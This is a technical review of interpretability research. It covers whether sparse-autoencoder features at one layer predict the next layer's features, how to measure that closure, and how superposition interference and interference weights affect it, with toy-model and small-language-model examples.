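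In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) treat choices such as dictionary size and sparsity as an explicit cutoff, a limit that the analyst sets on how much detail to resolve. The implicit cutoff is the finest structure that the network has learned. They argue that a good dictionary should not resolve detail finer than the implicit cutoff. If the discarded part $r$ contained only such detail, it would have little effect on $z'$. Their paper is a research agenda for finding guarantees, or at least diagnostics, of when fine detail is safe to ignore.

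### Four demands on the rule

"The features predict the next features" can mean at least four things, and a network may satisfy one of them without satisfying the others.

The weakest form of closure allows any rule to make the prediction, and a language model may meet it almost trivially. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that in standard transformers, different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. They ran billions of comparisons on six models without finding a collision, and recovered exact prompts from the activations at a single layer. If the feature strengths also differed on every prompt, a rule could identify the prompt from their exact values and look up the next features in a table. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the strengths differ, because it assumes smooth functions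 and an encoder's thresholds are not smooth. Where they do differ, the table would predict the next features without explaining how they arise.

A stricter requirement is that the rule be sparse, with each next feature depending on only a few current ones. Suppose a next feature is the average of 1,000 current features. An exact rule exists, but no rule that uses only a few of them comes close to it. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, compare the difference to that between a Python function with 5 arguments and one with 32,000, which nobody could reason about.

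A sparse rule can predict perfectly on the training text and still be wrong about interventions. For example, a layer's input might contain three numbers, $p$, $q$ and $s$. The dictionary has features for $p$ and $q$, while $s$ stays in $r$. In all the training text, $p$ equals $q$ and $s$ is zero. The layer computes a next feature $t = q + s$. The rule "$t$ equals $p$" uses a single connection and is never wrong on the training text. But if someone sets $p$ to zero and leaves $q$ alone, the rule predicts that $t$ will become zero, when in fact $t$ doesn't change. Research on causal abstraction, which studies when a simple causal model matches a detailed one, is concerned with whether the two agree under interventions like this.

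The rule "$t$ equals $q$" still holds in that experiment, and under any other change to $p$ or $q$ on the training text. It fails on a new kind of text in which $s$ is 5. Validity outside the training distribution is therefore a further requirement, and the rule doesn't meet it because the dictionary has no feature for $s$. Dictionary training rewards the reconstruction of common activations, so a direction that is inactive in the training text gets no feature.

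A rule can meet a later demand without meeting an earlier one. For example, the rule that averages 1,000 features responds correctly to interventions on any of them but is not sparse.

### Measuring closure error

For prediction on a given body of text, the most direct measure is the share of the next features' variance that the best available rule leaves unexplained:

$$\varepsilon = \min_{G \in \mathcal{G}} \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|z' - G(z)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|z' - \bar z'\|^2},$$

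where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the text, $\bar z'$ is the mean of $z'$, and $\mathcal{G}$ is the class of rules under consideration. If $\mathcal{G}$ contains every rule, $\varepsilon$ is exactly the extra variance that $r$ explains, because $z$ and $r$ together determine $z'$. In the toy layer, if $q$ and $s$ varied independently with variances of 9 and 1, $\varepsilon$ for $t$ would be 0.1. With a narrower class, part of the error comes from the rule's simplicity. To separate the two, one can fit a second rule of the same kind that also receives $r$ and see how much it improves.

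A low $\varepsilon$ can be misleading in the residual stream. Each block only adds to what is already there, so many features persist from one layer to the next, and a rule that copies them will look accurate even if it misses everything the layer computes. *ReSAE* (2026) predicts a later activation from an earlier one with a fitted affine map (a matrix plus a constant), subtracts the prediction, and trains an SAE on the remainder. This is meant to make each dictionary describe only what is new at its layer. The same subtraction would make a closure test harder to pass by copying.

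A second approach measures how much the model's output changes when the rule's predictions replace the next layer's features. The predictions are decoded, the rest of the model is run, and its next-token probabilities are compared with the original ones, usually by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only if the two sets of probabilities agree. This weights errors by their effect on the output, but it also counts the second dictionary's reconstruction error, which the rule does not cause.

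Researchers often report the rise in the model's prediction loss instead of the KL divergence. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* uses this measure to compare dictionaries of three sizes. The loss depends only on the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. If that probability was 0.5 and the substitution only redistributes the other 0.5 among wrong tokens, the loss stays the same while the KL divergence rises. Substituting one dictionary's reconstruction doesn't test closure either, because the dictionary's encoder, like a transcoder's, still receives the true activation.

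### Why mutual information misbehaves

Informational closure is defined by comparing mutual informations. This comparison works for the discrete random processes that Rosas and colleagues study, but not for a deterministic layer with continuous values. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) explain why in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*. If a network's inputs vary continuously, their mutual information with a hidden layer is infinite. If the inputs come from a finite list and the nonlinearity is strictly increasing, the mutual information equals the entropy of the inputs for practically any weights. In both cases, arbitrarily small differences in the activations preserve the information.

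The gap in mutual information fails as a measure of closure in two cases. First, suppose that $q$ and $s$ in the toy layer vary continuously and independently. The full activation then has infinite mutual information with $t$, while $q$ alone has a finite amount, so the gap is infinite whether $s$ is large or small. Second, suppose that the inputs are a finite list of prompts and $q$ is different for each. Then $q$ identifies the prompt, so both quantities equal the entropy of $t$ and the gap is zero, even if $s$ accounts for most of $t$'s variance.

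A useful estimate of mutual information requires limiting the resolution. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) lists the usual methods: binning values, adding noise, or using kernel or variational estimators. Binning is easy, but the result depends on the bin size, and Goldfeld and colleagues show that it actually tracks how tightly the activations cluster. They instead added Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron, which makes the mutual information a finite property of the noisy network. A small network that classified handwritten digits made 50 errors without noise, 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and about 2,200 with noise of standard deviation 0.5.

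With noise, the toy layer's gap behaves sensibly. If $s$ is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the noise on $t$ has standard deviation $\beta$, knowing $s$ as well as $q$ adds

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \sigma^2/\beta^2\right)\ \text{bits}.$$

For $\sigma = 0.1$, this is half a bit if $\beta$ is also 0.1 and about 3.3 bits if $\beta$ is 0.01, so a closure error in bits means little without the noise level. The error is also hard to estimate in high dimensions, because the number of samples a good general estimator needs grows exponentially with the dimension.

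An alternative is to limit the predictors. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes $\mathcal{V}$-usable information, which measures how much an input reduces the uncertainty of the best predictor in a chosen class $\mathcal{V}$. It equals ordinary mutual information when $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function. Limiting $\mathcal{V}$ suits the demand for a simple rule. But processing can make information more usable, as decrypting a message does, so a linear rule might predict the next features better from the current features than from the raw activation. Comparing the two could then give a negative closure error. Comparing $z$ alone with $z$ and $r$ together avoids this, as long as $\mathcal{V}$ includes predictors that don't use $r$.

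### Predicting features from features

The simplest way to link features in different layers is by direction. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) pairs each feature with the one in another dictionary whose decoder direction has the highest cosine similarity (1 for parallel directions, 0 for perpendicular ones). *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) looks for the one-to-one reordering that best aligns two whole dictionaries. Both methods need only the dictionaries' weights. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) notes that comparing decoder directions ignores the data passing through the model. Such comparisons are suited to finding features that persist, but closure also concerns features that a layer newly computes.

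Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, measured how much this approach misses. They trained dictionaries on three places in the small language model Pythia-160M: the residual stream after layer 7, the output of the layer-8 MLP, and the residual stream after layer 8. They searched 20 million tokens for triples in which a feature of the layer-7 stream and a feature of the MLP output jointly predict a feature of the layer-8 stream. They tested 262,735 candidates by removing the MLP feature's contribution wherever both source features were active.

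In 38,125 of the triples, the removal changed the target feature by at least two of its standard deviations. In 88.0% of these, neither source feature had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the target, and in 62.1%, neither reached even 0.4. On the larger Gemma-3-4B, where the team tested only the 30,000 top-ranked candidates, the corresponding figure for the 0.7 threshold was 53.6%.

Direction alone is therefore a poor guide to the rule that connects features. The experiment does not test closure, though, because the MLP features come from the layer's actual output, which already reflects the influence of $r$. It also removed only the MLP feature, so it does not show whether the old-stream feature was necessary. A smaller experiment removed the old-stream feature, which changed the MLP feature by at least two standard deviations in 3,765 of the 4,096 top-ranked pairs.

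Farnik and colleagues went further and trained the dictionaries so that the rule between them would be sparse. They place one SAE before an MLP and one after it, and use the rule $G_0$, with the MLP as $F$. They train with the usual reconstruction losses plus a penalty on the slopes of the output features with respect to the input features. With 32 features active on each side, at most 1,024 slopes per token can be nonzero, which keeps the calculation manageable. Training such a pair takes about twice as long as training one ordinary SAE.

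On Pythia-410m, the penalty greatly reduced the number of large slopes and made reconstruction slightly worse. The slopes were also sparser in the trained model than in a copy with random weights, so the sparsity partly reflects what the model has learned. To check whether slopes describe large changes as well as small ones, the team subtracted 1 from input features whose median strength was 2.5. For 97.7% of feature pairs, the slope almost exactly predicted the size of the change in the output feature.

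A rule can be nonlinear even if its response to each feature, varied alone, is a straight line. For example, the product $ab$ is linear in $a$ for any fixed $b$, but the slope is $b$, which varies with the input. The blog post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* gives such input-dependent slopes as a reason not to build circuits from SAE features. More importantly for closure, $G_0$ runs the MLP on $D(z)$, which leaves out $r$. The 97.7% therefore applies to the MLP's response to reconstructed activations, and its response to the real ones could differ.

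Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *SCALAR*, tested how many connections the rule needs. They removed connections between two dictionaries, starting with the least important, and recorded the KL divergence from the original model's output after each cut. A smaller area under the curve means fewer connections suffice. In a four-layer toy model with 216,000 parameters, Farnik and colleagues' method reduced the total area across the MLPs by 8.5% compared with ordinary TopK SAEs, though it did worse in the first and last layers.

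Fillingham and colleagues also propose "staircase" SAEs, in which each layer's dictionary contains all the earlier layers' features plus some new ones. Across whole transformer blocks, these SAEs reduced the area by 63% relative to the number of possible connections but increased it by 29% in absolute terms. The larger dictionaries have many more possible connections, so whether the rule counts as sparser depends on whether sparsity is measured relative to that number or in absolute terms. The curve also includes the damage from replacing activations with reconstructions, even when every connection is in place.

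The blog post *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* comes closer to measuring the effect of $r$. It writes each feature in Pythia-70m as a function of a weighted sum of earlier features plus a term for their reconstruction errors, then drops the error term. The resulting model computes its features layer by layer from earlier features and the initial residual stream, taking only the attention patterns and normalisation scales from the original. Its reconstructions improved with more connections, but levelled off before they were as accurate as those of ordinary dictionaries, which receive the true activations. The gap remained even with full connectivity, because small errors in the first layer corrupted the inputs to the second and grew in later layers. Many of the dictionaries' features never fired, which already made the reconstructions poor, so better dictionaries might leave a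 smaller gap.

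## Interference between features that share dimensions

Interference comes from overlap between the network's own feature directions, so even a perfect dictionary of features would not remove it. Reconstruction error, by contrast, comes from flaws in the dictionary.

### Signal and interference in a toy model

The idea comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*, in which Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to squeeze a long list of feature strengths into a short vector and then recover the list. In their notation $x$ is the list of true feature strengths, and the activation is $h = Wx$. Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction of feature $i$. The network reads the features back along the same directions, adds a constant $b_i$ to each (the bias) and applies ReLU:

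$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

The matrix $W^\top W$ contains the dot product of every pair of directions. For a single feature, the formula becomes

$$x'_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\|W_i\|^2 x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (W_i \cdot W_j)\, x_j + b_i\Big).$$

The first term, from the diagonal of $W^\top W$, is the signal, and the sum, from the off-diagonal entries, is the interference. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) point out in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that the same formula describes a very simple circuit whose task is to copy each feature to the next layer. That makes it a convenient test case for closure, with $x$ as the current features and $x'$ as the next ones.

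Representing another feature lowers the error on that feature but raises the error on others through interference, and training balances these effects. Elhage and colleagues note that without the ReLU, representing more features than dimensions is never worthwhile. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case where a ReLU makes this worthwhile. Two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions, so $h = x_1 - x_2$. Each is on, at strength 1, with probability $p$, independently of the other. Reading $\text{ReLU}(h)$ for the first and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$ for the second gives the right answer unless both are on, in which case they cancel and both outputs are zero. The expected squared error is $2p^2$. Dropping one feature and storing the other perfectly gives an error of $p$. If each feature is on 5% of the time, the error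 is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 with dropping. A linear readout would explain only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features were.

### Five features in two dimensions

The five features that Elhage and colleagues' network stored in two dimensions were equally important, and each was active 5% of the time. Their directions formed a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and, at unit length, have an overlap of $\cos 72° = 0.309$. The others are 144° apart and have an overlap of $-0.809$. With the features numbered around the pentagon, the readouts before the bias and ReLU are as follows:

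| Active features | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at strength 1 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| 1 and 3 at strength 1 | 0.191 | 0.618 | 0.191 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 at strength 0.618 | 0.191 | 0.618 | 0.191 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

When only feature 1 is active, the network can remove all the interference. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, and a bias of about −0.31 brings the two positive values down to zero. The bias also cuts the signal from 1 to 0.691, but lengthening the feature directions compensates for this. With a squared length of 1.447 and a bias of −0.447, the output is exactly 1 for feature 1 and 0 for the rest. The correction is exact only at full strength. A feature at strength 0.5 would have an output of 0.276.

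The filter fails when features 1 and 3 are both active. Their directions add up to 0.618 times the direction of feature 2, which lies between them. Feature 2 therefore reads 0.618 even though it is inactive, while features 1 and 3 read 0.191 each. After the bias of −0.31 is added, only feature 2 is above zero.

A better decoder cannot solve this, because the last two rows of the table have the same activation. Shi and colleagues give a similar example with three directions 120° apart, where activating all three equally produces the same activation as activating none. Knowing which strengths are possible can help. If every feature in the pentagon were either 0 or 1, feature 2 could not be 0.618, and the 32 possible patterns would produce 31 different activations, with only "all on" and "all off" sharing one.

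Shi and colleagues review a classical result that the squared overlaps between $n$ unit directions in $m$ dimensions add up to at least $n(n-m)/m$, counting each pair twice. For five directions in two dimensions, the minimum is 7.5. The regular pentagon attains this minimum, so no other arrangement of five unit directions in two dimensions has less total squared overlap.

### How large interference is in many dimensions

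In a space with a thousand dimensions, single overlaps can be very small, and the problem is how they add up. Svozil (2025), in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy*, derives an estimate for random directions. The squared coordinates of a unit vector in $d$ dimensions sum to 1, so on average each is $1/d$. The overlap between two random directions therefore has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. If $k$ features are active at strength 1 and their overlaps with the feature being read are uncorrelated, the variances add, and the interference has a standard deviation of about

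$$\sqrt{k/d}.$$

With 40 active features in 1,000 dimensions, the interference is 0.2, compared with a signal of 1. Sparsity reduces it, so with only 10 active features it would be 0.1.

Even noise of 0.2 can cause many errors, because the readout has to reject so many inactive features. Suppose there are 16,000 features and the interference is roughly normally distributed. If a feature counts as present when it reads above 0.5, about 100 inactive features will pass on a typical input, more than twice the number of active ones. Raising the threshold to 0.8 cuts the false readings to about one for every two inputs, but about six of the 40 active features fall below it. In a deep network, both kinds of error pass into the next layer, where they may grow or die out.

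The estimate also assumes that positive and negative overlaps cancel. If forty typical overlaps of 0.032 all had the same sign, they would add up to 1.26, which is more than the signal. Learned directions are also not random. *Structural Instability of Feature Composition* (2026) examines features learned from CLEVR, a set of computer-generated images of simple objects. Features of the same kind, such as colours, and features that often occur together, such as "shiny" and "metal", overlap by about 0.15, far more than random directions would.

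An overlap has no effect on inputs where only one of the two features is active and nothing reads the other. In a sum of dictionary features, the overlap between two directions matters only when both are active. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, build this into a measure they call effective interference. For features $i$ and $j$ with directions $d_i$ and $d_j$ and strengths $z_i$ and $z_j$, it is

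$$I_{ij} = (d_i \cdot d_j)\ \Pr(\text{both active})\ \mathbb{E}[z_i z_j \mid \text{both active}].$$

Two features that never occur together have zero effective interference even if they point in exactly opposite directions.

The toy models of Elhage and colleagues learned to arrange features according to which ones occurred together. When features tended to occur together, the networks made their directions orthogonal if there were enough dimensions. If there were too few, the networks placed the directions close together, so that the interference was positive. With fewer still, they merged the features into one direction. Features that never occurred together tended to interfere, negatively where possible, because a ReLU removes negative interference on inactive features.

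### Does interference break closure?

Closure requires only that the features' current values together predict all their next values. When features interfere, the next value of feature 1 depends on features 2 to 5 as well as on feature 1, so feature 1 alone cannot predict it. This does not by itself break closure, because features 2 to 5 are also among the features used to predict.

If the true feature strengths are known and the list of features is complete, interference does not harm closure. The toy model's formula, $\text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$, takes only features as input. For the pentagon with unit directions and features 1 and 3 active, it predicts an output of 0.309 for feature 2 and zero for the rest. This is exactly what the network produces, even though it is a poor copy of the input. Closure also holds for any next layer $F$ if $h = Wx$ exactly, because the layer's output is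 then $F(Wx)$, which depends only on $x$.

A rule that accounts for interference needs many more connections. The pentagon has 25 couplings, five of which do the intended copying. A list of 16,000 features has 256 million couplings to the same list at the next layer. A rule restricted to the intended connections is far simpler, but it predicts 0.691 for each of features 1 and 3 and zero for feature 2, and all three predictions are wrong.

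The random-direction example gives an idea of how much accuracy this restriction can lose. Suppose that 40 of the 16,000 features are active on average, independently of one another, and that the layer copies them through 1,000 dimensions without a threshold. Each feature is almost always off, so its own variation contributes a variance of only about 0.0025, while interference contributes 0.04. The best rule that predicts each next feature from its own current strength therefore has a closure error of 0.94, which means it leaves 94% of the variance unexplained. If each next feature is instead 1 when the readout exceeds 0.8 and 0 otherwise, the closure error of the best such rule falls to about 0.17, even though the overlaps are unchanged. In both cases, the rule that keeps every coupling has no error.

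The true feature strengths have been given so far, but in a real network researchers have to infer them from the activation and may get them wrong. In the pentagon, for example, features 1 and 3 might be active while the inferred list contains only feature 2 at 0.618. This list names the wrong feature but still predicts the next layer correctly, because both lists describe the same activation and the network's next step depends only on the activation. A mistaken list breaks closure only if it also loses information about the activation that the next layer uses.

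Thresholds can cause this loss, as in the earlier example of four features in two dimensions. In the pentagon, the threshold that filters out interference can also remove a real feature. With unit directions and a bias of −0.309, an activation with feature 1 at 0.5 and feature 2 at 0.1 gives a reading of 0.222 for feature 1 and zero for every other feature. An activation with feature 1 alone at 0.531 gives the same readings.

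How well features can be inferred depends on the decoder. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes the direction in which a network writes a feature from the direction used to read it. Suppose "cat" is written along $(1, 0)$ and "happy" along $(0.6, 0.8)$. Reading along $(1, 0)$ gives the strength of "cat" plus 0.6 times the strength of "happy", but reading along $(1, -0.75)$ gives the strength of "cat" alone. Interference therefore comes from overlap between one feature's reading direction and another's writing direction. When features outnumber dimensions, no choice of reading directions can remove all of it.

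Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions are needed to read every possible combination of $k$ active features to a fixed accuracy. With one fixed linear readout, the number grows almost as fast as $k^2$. It is roughly proportional to $k$ with a nonlinear method that searches for the feature list with the smallest total strength consistent with the activation. A standard SAE encoder is a linear readout with a bias and an activation function, and these additions barely reduce the number of dimensions needed. These are worst-case results, so an encoder may do much better on the combinations that text usually produces. Still, they show that the features an SAE can read may differ from those the network holds, even when every direction is correct.

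Closure can also fail when the list omits an interfering feature. Suppose the list for the pentagon includes features 1, 3, 4 and 5 but not 2. If feature 1 is active at strength 1, its next value is 0.691 when feature 2 is off and 1 when feature 2 is fully on. The listed features have the same values in both cases, so they cannot determine the next value. Svozil writes this effect as an extra term in the readout, which is the part of the activation that the list omits, projected onto the direction being read.

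Overlap makes a missing feature affect unrelated features as well as the later features that use it. For example, if features had random directions in a 1,000-dimensional activation, ten active features missing from the dictionary would add noise of about 0.1 to every readout. A constant can absorb the average of this contribution, much as an effective bias would, but not its variation from input to input.

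Interference by itself breaks simple closure, in which the rule for predicting the features' next state uses only a few intended connections. It breaks closure in general only when the feature list is missing information the prediction needs, either because the readout discarded it or because the dictionary never included it.

### Noise or useful structure

Whether a simple rule can ignore the overlaps depends on whether they help the network make its predictions. In an informal note that they present with low confidence, Olah and colleagues describe interference weights, the unwanted connections that superposition creates between features, as essentially noise that makes the network's predictions worse or at least does not improve them.

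*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) argues that interference can be incidental or structural. It is incidental if two unrelated features, such as "marine biology" and "abstract algebra", share dimensions only because they rarely occur together. It is structural if the overlap represents a real relationship, such as the order of the days of the week. Deleting incidental overlap from a rule would simplify it, but deleting structural overlap could remove part of what the network computes.

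In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) give the clearest demonstration of useful interference. They trained the same kind of toy model on real text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage of Wikipedia, so the true features were known but had realistic correlations. The network recovered almost nothing when "Beatles" was the only word in the input, but it explained more than half of the word's variance in real passages. Other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles". When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed most of the false signal.

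The directions for the months formed a circle, with "Christmas" near "December", so "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". A passage that mentioned every month gave almost no false signal because the months' contributions cancelled.

This arrangement was more common when dimensions were scarce or when training penalised large weights (weight decay), because words that reinforce one another can have shorter vectors. Many words still needed filtering. In a model with 800 dimensions, a linear readout could explain half the variance of the 522 most frequent words, but 4,073 others needed a nonlinear one.

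The diagonal of $W^\top W$, which holds each word's connection to itself, is not enough to identify the useful connections in this network. For "Beatles", keeping only that connection would miss almost all of the signal. The signal from other words depends on correlations in the training text, so a passage that used the name in an unfamiliar context could lack it. The experiment shows that training can make interference useful. But the network only had to reproduce its input and its features were single words, so this does not show how much of the interference in a language model is useful.

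Evidence from language models is less direct. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that language models align related features to encode relations and share information. Its evidence comes from a fairly small set of features that people had also rated. Costa and Tolooshams measured effective interference in SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, with 16,384 features and 40 active at a time. During training, overall overlap between feature directions rose, while effective interference fell from its peak. This suggests that training separated features that occurred together and left the others to overlap.

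Substantial interference remained in SAEs whose encoder and decoder directions could differ. Positive and negative interactions together came to roughly 40–50% of the average squared length of the reconstruction. The positive ones outweighed the negative ones by about 15–25% of that squared length, whereas they would have nearly balanced if the directions were random. Features that were often strongly active together tended to have overlapping decoder directions, but each feature's encoder direction picked up little of the others, much as in the "cat" and "happy" example. This measure can't show whether the overlap is useful, because a positive value means only that two contributions lengthen the reconstruction when they combine. It also describes the features of an SAE, which may not be the ones the language model uses.

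In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found signs that interference harms performance. They estimated directions for separate concepts and used the angles between them to predict which combinations a model would get wrong. For a question about the capital of Spain asked in Spanish, for example, they estimated the direction for the fact from an English version of the question and the direction for the language from other Spanish text. They tested the method on small models that translate commands into actions, and on language models that answered multi-step questions or recalled facts in several languages. Models combined concepts reliably when their directions were nearly orthogonal and tended to fail when the directions were close.

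These directions come from activations on example texts and are only a stand-in for features. The correlation could have another cause, such as a shortage of training text about certain concepts, which might both bring their directions closer together and make the model unreliable. But the predictions did not require running the model on the combined inputs. If interference causes the errors, the directions of the separate concepts already contain some of the information needed to predict those errors.

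## Interference weights between features

The rule that exactly predicted the toy model's next features had to include every coupling between them. A language model has far too many couplings for anyone to read, so a usable rule must omit most of them. Whether such a rule can still predict well depends on how many couplings matter, and we could not learn that even from a perfect dictionary.

### Virtual weights

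A virtual weight is the direct linear connection between two features. If feature $j$ writes to the residual stream along $d_j$ and a later feature $i$ reads from it along $e_i$, the virtual weight from $j$ to $i$ is

$$U_{ij} = e_i \cdot d_j .$$

If a fixed matrix $M$ lies between the two features, the weight is $e_i \cdot M d_j$. Dunefsky and colleagues showed that with transcoders, feature $j$ adds its strength times this weight to the input of feature $i$. The strength changes with the model's input but the weight does not, so a table of virtual weights looks like a rule that holds in every context. Shi and colleagues caution that such a weight is a property of the transcoders and describes the model only as far as the transcoders match it. The calculation also treats attention patterns as fixed and does not show that feature $j$ can lift feature $i$ over its threshold.

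All these connections share the residual stream. In the earlier example of 16,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the reading and writing directions contain only 32 million numbers, too few for the network to set all 256 million connection weights separately. When training strengthens a useful connection, it also changes the connections of other features whose directions overlap with that pair's. Olah and colleagues call this weight superposition. It produces interference weights, which can be large even between unrelated features.

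### Two definitions of interference

Olah and colleagues consider two ways to separate real weights from interference. One compares each weight with an ideal weight, the value the connection would have if features did not have to share dimensions:

$$U_{ij} = U_{ij}^{\text{ideal}} + U_{ij}^{\text{interference}} .$$

Another way to tell real weights from interference is to remove a weight and measure the change in the network's loss, $\Delta L(U_{ij})$. The weight is real if the loss rises and interference if the loss falls or stays the same.

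The definitions can classify the same weight differently. Suppose a connection should have a weight of 1 but sharing dimensions reduces it to 0.7. Compared with the ideal, the weight contains −0.3 of interference, but judged by the loss, all of it is real because removing it would raise the loss. In Prieto and colleagues' experiment with Wikipedia words, if the ideal circuit only copies each word, the connection from "December" to "Christmas" is pure interference, even though it lowers the loss.

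Ideal weights are also hard to determine. One could turn the virtual weights into free parameters and continue training, but the enlarged network might change its features or learn connections that the small one never approximated. Summing the weights needed for separate jobs can also give the wrong result. Suppose two features point in opposite directions along one dimension and the network has to double both. A single weight of 2 doubles both, but summing the weights for each job would give 4.

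### Toy networks with known circuits

In a toy network, researchers know which connections the task requires. Olah and colleagues trained one to copy 100 features through 20 dimensions, with each feature active 2% of the time. Of its 10,000 virtual weights, only the 100 that connect a feature to itself are intended. If the feature directions had unit length, the squares of the other 9,900 weights would add up to at least 400, by the lower bound on squared overlaps, and their root-mean-square size would be at least 0.2.

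The team then trained a second copy from a different random seed and plotted each weight against its counterpart. The intended weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights were unrelated. The task determines the intended weights, but the interference depends on how each network happens to arrange its features. With longer training, the intended weights agreed perfectly, and the interference weights became more structured but still did not match. Bricken and colleagues had found a similar pattern when they compared two language models, which was one of the original reasons to suspect interference. This comparison is weaker evidence in language models, because two models may also learn different useful connections.

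In this network, size alone is a good guide to which weights are real. It is a poor guide in language models, where real and interference weights overlap in size. To reproduce the overlap, the team replaced copying with a more varied task,

$$y = \text{ReLU}(Ax + v),$$

where $A$ is a random matrix and every entry of $v$ is −0.1. The network had to pass 128 features through 16 dimensions. The features formed eight groups of 16, with connections only inside a group. About a tenth of the possible connections within each group were present, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. That makes about 205 intended weights out of 16,384.

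Intended and interference weights overlap in size because many intended weights are small. In the copying task, the intended weights should all be equal, so they stand out from the interference. Here, a quarter of them should be below 0.25, which is also the typical size of the dot product between random unit vectors in 16 dimensions. A cutoff that removes most of the interference also removes real connections. The overlap was hard to produce and did not persist when the team trained the networks to convergence.

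Arora, Acharya and colleagues (*Matryoshka attribution*, 2026) reproduced this network's behaviour, although they had to keep the matrix that compresses the features fixed instead of training it. They compared several ways of ranking the weights. The methods that Olah and colleagues had tested take little compute and multiply a weight by a measure of how often or how strongly its two features are active together. Arora and colleagues instead trained a score for each weight so that, however many of the highest-ranked weights were kept, those weights alone did the task as well as possible. This method found the intended connections far more reliably.

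Arora and colleagues' comparison also revealed a problem with testing weights one at a time. Suppose two features always fire together at equal strength and have weights of +1 and −1 to the same target. Removing either weight changes the target, so both look important, but removing both changes nothing. When they removed all the weights that their learned ranking placed low, the loss could be lower than with the full set of weights. The pruned network then did the intended task better than the original but no longer predicted exactly what the original would do, so a lower task loss doesn't show that a rule describes the network more accurately.

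### A one-layer language model

Turner and colleagues looked for interference weights in a real, though tiny, language model. It has one layer, a 256-dimensional residual stream and 2.9 million parameters, and they trained it on English text and code. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and multiplied out the matrices between all the interpretable endpoints, which are the 4,096 vocabulary tokens, the 1,024 positions, the transcoder features and the logits. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before converting scores to probabilities.

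The result is a table of about 331 million virtual weights, more than a hundred times the number of original parameters. The direct path from input to output alone accounts for about 21 million of them (5,120 × 4,096). The table reproduces the original model exactly if the transcoder's reconstruction error is added back for every token.

For example, in the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN". But the largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" raises the logit of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The attention path contributes most to "ely", and the MLP path to "ATION". The model predicts "E" because every path gives it a fairly high score, though none scores it highest. The "utions" example does not depend on the quality of the dictionary, because both of its endpoints are tokens.

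### Effectiveness and helpfulness

To decide which weights matter, Turner and colleagues measure two things. *Effectiveness* is how much a weight changes the model's output, whether for better or worse. They estimate the KL divergence between the output probabilities with and without the weight as

$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}_p(a)\big],$$

where $a$ lists what the weight adds to each logit, and the variance weights each token by its output probability $p$. Adding the same amount to every logit has no effect on the probabilities, and the variance is then zero. For a weight $w$ from a source of strength $s$ to a single logit $j$, the formula becomes

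$$\tfrac12\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j(1-p_j)\big].$$

A large weight can be ineffective because of the factor $p_j(1-p_j)$. For a source active at strength 1, a weight of 2 to a token with a probability of one in a million scores 0.000002. A weight of 0.5 to a token with a probability of 0.3 scores about 0.026, roughly 13,000 times as much.

*Helpfulness* is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed. For a weight to a single logit, it is

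$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log\!\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + s w\,\mathbf{1}_{j=t}\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{j=t}$ is 1 if $j$ is the token that actually comes next and 0 otherwise. For the weight from "IN" to "utions", the second term is always zero in the training text. The first is negative whenever a positive weight is in use, so this weight can only do harm. But it does very little, because its effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking those weights by effectiveness instead of size moves "E" up to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" even more often.

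A feature's largest weights are sometimes helpful. For example, the largest weights of a feature that responds to Chinese text point to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. But for a feature that responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages, they point to Arabic-script tokens. Ranking weights by effectiveness instead of size moves the Arabic-script ones down the list, though harmful weights remain mixed in with helpful ones.

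Large weights can also cancel. One feature fires on line breaks in blocks of code declarations, and its largest positive input weights come from token positions. Position has little net effect on the feature, though, because the same positions also affect it through attention, and the two contributions add up to a nearly constant amount. The more effective inputs include whitespace tokens, whose negative weights help stop the feature from firing on them.

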